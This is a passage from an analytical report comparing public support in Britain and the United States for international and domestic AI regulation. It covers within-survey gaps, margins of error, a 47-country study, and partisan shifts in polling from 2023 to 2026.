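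ControlAI points out that large majorities supported even its technical proposals when they could have answered "don't know". Acquiescence could still explain that.

Rethink Priorities is more cautious, calling its own results preliminary and acknowledging that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions" instead of meaningful attitudes. The Future of Life Institute encourages independent researchers to run more studies like its 2025 survey. They could start by randomly assigning respondents the questions that sponsors have already published.

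## Support for international measures compared with domestic rules

In surveys from 2023 and 2024, people in Britain and the United States supported an international AI watchdog or inspection agency about as strongly as they supported domestic rules. By June 2026, American voters were clearly less supportive of shared international standards than of mandatory domestic testing. The difference was largest among Republicans, who had become more supportive of government testing since 2024.

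### Why the same people should answer both questions

Support for domestic and international measures can't be compared fairly across these surveys, because their samples, dates, wording and answer options all differed. Americans seem to much prefer domestic rules if one compares the 86% support Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards in September 2026 with the AI Policy Institute's June result for shared standards with other countries, which was 31 points lower. They seem to prefer international measures if one compares the 77% who backed an international agency in the Maryland survey with the 59% of the institute's respondents who backed national-security testing by their own government.

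A better comparison is the within-survey gap, the difference in support between an international and a domestic policy among the same respondents. If a panel attracts people who like regulation or who agree with whatever a pollster proposes, support for both policies rises, but the gap between them changes much less. The gap can also reflect differences between the two questions, such as the arguments presented with them.

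In this table, a positive gap means the international measure was more popular. The last column shows the largest margin of error the gap could have before weighting.

| Survey and international measure | Domestic measure | Gap | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues, US, February 2024: treaty and inspection agency, 77% | Government tests before software is used, 81% | −4 | 2.6 |
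| | Government audits of software in use, 77% | 0 | 2.7 |
| | New federal AI agency, 74% | +3 | 2.8 |
| | Disclosure of training data, 72% | +5 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI, Britain, October 2023: global watchdog, 78% | Registering large training runs, 74% | +4 | 3.0 |
| | Regulating the creation of models, 71% | +7 | 3.0 |
| | Power to block a model's release, 70% | +8 | 3.1 |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026: shared standards with other countries, 55% | Mandatory testing before release, 71% | −16 | 5.2 |
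| | Formal review before release, 65% | −10 | 5.5 |
| | Putting the federal testing centre into law, 64% | −9 | 5.5 |
| | National-security testing, 59% | −4 | 5.7 |

The two agencies in the Maryland survey are the closest match in the table. The federal one would monitor AI programs, define good practice, recommend rules to Congress and the executive branch, and enforce those they adopted. The international one would inspect large AI projects and check that they followed rules agreed by treaty. Support for the two agencies was almost the same.

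The other domestic measures in that survey, tests and audits, would cover software that makes decisions about loans, hiring, medical cover or government benefits, whereas the treaty would regulate large autonomous systems. A gap in support between these measures and the treaty therefore reflects what is being regulated as well as whether control is national or international.

Two older polls also had small gaps. In Morning Consult's 2017 poll, support for national and international regulation differed by 4 points. In Public First's American poll of May 2024, support for an international safety body was within 7 points of support for two domestic rules on AI-generated content. Only the AI Policy Institute's poll had larger gaps.

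### How much of a gap could be chance

The formula for the fall from goal to treaty in the 2023 polls also works for these gaps, with b as the share who back only the international measure and c as the share who back only the domestic one. It comes from giving a score of +1 to people in b, −1 to people in c and 0 to everyone else. The average score is b − c, the average of the squared scores is b + c, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the average. The standard error of the gap is therefore

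√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

and the margin of error is 1.96 times that.

The published totals don't reveal b and c, but they do limit them. In the Maryland survey, 26% did not back the federal agency, so at most 26% backed only the international one. By the same logic, at most 23% backed only the federal agency. About 2,400 people judged the international agency, and if all of them also judged the federal one, the largest possible margin is

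1.96 × √((0.26 + 0.23 − 0.03²)/2,400) = 0.028

or 2.8 points. It would be 2.3 points if all 3,610 people in the survey had answered both questions.

This worst case assumes that nobody rejected both agencies, which is unlikely, since some voters dislike regulation of any kind. If people's answers on the two agencies were unrelated, the margin would be 2.4 points, the same as for two separate samples of 2,400. If 13% backed only the international agency and 10% only the federal one, the margin would be 1.9 points. Asking the same people both questions therefore estimates the gap more precisely than using separate samples when people who like one measure tend to like the other, as they probably do here.

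The AI Policy Institute's poll was smaller, with 1,007 respondents. The margin of error for its 16-point gap between mandatory testing and shared standards is at most 5.2 points. It would be that large if 45% of respondents backed only testing and 29% backed only shared standards.

Weighting makes all of these margins larger. Pollsters measure this with the design effect, the number by which weighting multiplies the variance. Weighting multiplies the margin of error by the square root of that number. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 American adults. The square root is about 1.29, so a margin of 2.7 points becomes 3.5.

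In the AI Policy Institute's poll, weighting made the margin of error for a single percentage about 1.36 times as large. If weighting widens the margin for a gap by the same proportion, the 5.2-point margin becomes about 7 points. The 16-point gap is more than twice that, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The 10-point gap on formal review also exceeds its widened margin of about 7.5 points, but the 4-point gap on national-security testing does not exceed its margin.

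Kull and colleagues report margins of error of 1.3 to 1.8 points, about what the formula for a random sample gives at their levels of support, so they seem not to have widened the margins to account for weighting. Multiplying by the Annenberg survey's factor of 1.29 raises the largest margin on the gap between the two agencies from 2.8 to 3.6 points, which is more than the gap itself. Even the more realistic margin of 1.9 points rises to about 2.5. Rounding can also move a gap by up to a point, so it is safest to treat the two agencies as tied.

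ControlAI's results are slightly firmer. Support for the watchdog is 4 points higher than support for registering training runs, which barely exceeds the largest margin of error for that gap (3.8 points, using the same factor). It is 8 points higher than support for the power to block a release, about twice the margin of error for that gap.

### International law and national regulation in 47 countries

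A much larger study, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), also asked each respondent about both international and national regulation. Respondents agreed or disagreed with five different endings to the statement "I think AI systems … should be regulated by".

| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
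| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industries that use or develop AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, including 1,029 in the UK (KPMG, 2025). They used online panels and name the university and the professional services firm KPMG as the study's funders. Neither funder campaigns for an AI treaty.

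Support for international law was 7 points higher than support for regulation by the national government, and it ranked first in most countries. It ranged from 60% to 86% across countries, so it had a clear majority in both Britain and the United States. The exact gaps in those two countries are unclear because the study plots the country results on a chart without printing the percentages.

The wording of the questions made them easy to agree with. Only 70% agreed that AI regulation was needed, but 76% agreed that international law should regulate AI, so at least 6% of respondents endorsed international regulation without agreeing that AI needed regulating. Most respondents also wanted industry to regulate AI, which many supporters of strict international law would presumably oppose.

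Acquiescence should raise all five figures by similar amounts, so their order is more informative than their levels. The researchers suggest that international law came first because many AI platforms operate across borders. Distrust of national governments is another possible reason. In the United States and a dozen other countries, at least half of respondents had little confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. People who distrust their own government may like the idea of a law that stands above it, especially when the question does not specify who would enforce the law.

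The study is good evidence that the word "international" does not put most people off. It is weaker evidence of their views on frontier AI, because each statement named a specific application of AI. International law is also a broader idea than a treaty with inspectors.

### Vagueness, danger and bans

ControlAI's watchdog had 4 points more support than registering large training runs because fewer respondents were undecided about it. More people probably understood what a watchdog is than what a training run is. Among people who took a side, 91% supported the watchdog and 90% supported registration, which makes it less likely that the watchdog was more popular because it was vaguer than the domestic measures.

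In the AI Policy Institute's results, 85% of respondents who took a side supported mandatory testing and 68% supported shared standards. This 17-point gap excludes undecided respondents, so they don't explain it. The shared standards were at least as vague as the testing bill, so vagueness did not guarantee support.

Government testing of decision-making software was the most concrete and most popular of the Maryland survey's measures in the table. Respondents read that the government would test software used, for example, to decide who gets a bank loan or food stamps. They then read five arguments against the tests. Majorities found four of them convincing, but 81% still supported the tests. Respondents read only one argument against the international agency, so the 4-point difference in support may understate how much more popular the tests were.

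There is only weak evidence that mentioning serious harm raises support. The Maryland briefing on the international agency mentioned human extinction, while the proposal for the federal agency mentioned only "potential problems", yet support for the two agencies was nearly equal. Respondents had already read about the dangers of AI, which may have reduced the effect. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the question on national-security testing had the most alarming list of dangers but received less support than the question on formal review, which mentioned only "serious risks".

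The content of the objections better explains the institute's results. The case against mandatory testing was that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. The case against shared standards also included foreign influence and competition from China. Opposition was 13% for testing and 26% for shared standards. Both Democrats (28% compared with 15%) and Republicans (33% compared with 14%) were more likely to oppose the standards than testing, so the objections seem to have swayed people in both parties.

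Comparing support for bans can also mislead when the bans cover different things. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 60% supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI and 86% supported a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people or events. Deepfakes are a familiar harm and superintelligence does not yet exist, so the 26-point difference is not evidence that people prefer domestic bans to international ones. Support for banning deepfakes was similar in Maryland's survey, where 84% would ban them from campaign advertising and 86% would ban sharing pornographic ones without consent.

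Support also varies with the kind of advanced AI that would be banned. In January 2025, ControlAI found 75% support in Britain for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, 63% for prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 60% for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. A fair comparison of support for a treaty and a national law would therefore need both to ban the same thing. ControlAI's 2023 results come closest, with 60% support for a ban by treaty and 60% for a ban by public policy, but both figures may come from a single question.

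### The parties change places on domestic rules

In the 2024 Maryland survey, Republicans were 13 points less supportive than Democrats of both an international AI agency and a federal one. The survey therefore gives no sign that Republicans objected to an agency being international. Since then, they have caught up with or overtaken Democrats in support for testing, but they remain less supportive of measures that involve other countries.

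| Survey | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, February 2024 | Treaty and inspection agency | 84% | 71% | 13 |
| | New federal AI agency | 81% | 68% | 13 |
| | Government tests before use | 88% | 76% | 12 |
| | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 85% | 77% | 8 |
| Maryland, July–August 2025 | Government tests before use | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | 2 |
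| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Shared standards with other countries | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| | Mandatory testing before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| | National-security testing | 56% | 65% | −9 |

Between the 2024 and 2025 Maryland surveys, Republican support rose by 8 points for both tests and audits and by 10 for disclosure of training data, according to the Program for Public Consultation. Republican support for the weapons treaty fell by 2 points. Democratic support fell for all four measures. Republicans supported the treaty and the tests about equally in 2024, but in 2025 their support was 9 points higher for the tests.

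The two surveys sampled different populations, so a shift in either party's answers to a single question is not a reliable measure of changing opinion. The 9-point gap among Republicans is harder to explain this way, because the change of sample would have to affect their answers about tests and treaties differently. If about 400 of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error on that gap would be at most 6 points before weighting and about 8 after.

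The change of president is the most likely cause. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Republicans may have become more willing to let the federal government inspect software, and Democrats less willing. Trust in the people who would do the testing fits the results better than simple support for Trump's policy, because the White House had just released a plan that recommended against regulating AI. It would also explain why support for the treaty did not rise among Republicans, since a UN agency would enforce it.

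Trump's position had shifted by the time of the 2026 polls. Fudan University describes his administration as first dismantling the AI rules it inherited and later trying to learn more about frontier AI and gain more control over its use, partly through an executive order of 2 June 2026. In early May, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national-security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan. In the AI Policy Institute's poll a month later, 65% of Republicans supported similar tests when the question did not name Trump and included the critics' argument. Trump's name may have raised support in the ARI poll, but so may the lack of a counterargument.

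Republicans also account for nearly all of the small overall gap between national-security testing and shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. They preferred the testing by 16 points and Democrats by 1, while independents preferred the shared standards by 4. The institute's crosstabs show 339 Republicans in the sample, so the margin of error on the 16-point gap is at most about 10 points, or 13 after weighting.

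Partisanship can't explain the whole preference for domestic rules, though. Mandatory testing was more popular than shared standards in every group, by 23 points among Republicans, 17 among Democrats and 9 among independents. The difference among independents could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be.

Party differences were greater when Fox News (2026) asked voters in May to choose between coordination and independence. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred independence. The parties differed less on the purpose of regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public's interests ahead of innovation.

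Age had the opposite pattern. Voters aged 65 or over were 22 points more likely than those under 30 to put the public's interests first (88% against 66%), but only 5 points more likely to favour coordination (54% against 49%). Among Republicans, 77% put the public first and about 60% wanted the country to act alone, so more than a third must have held both views.
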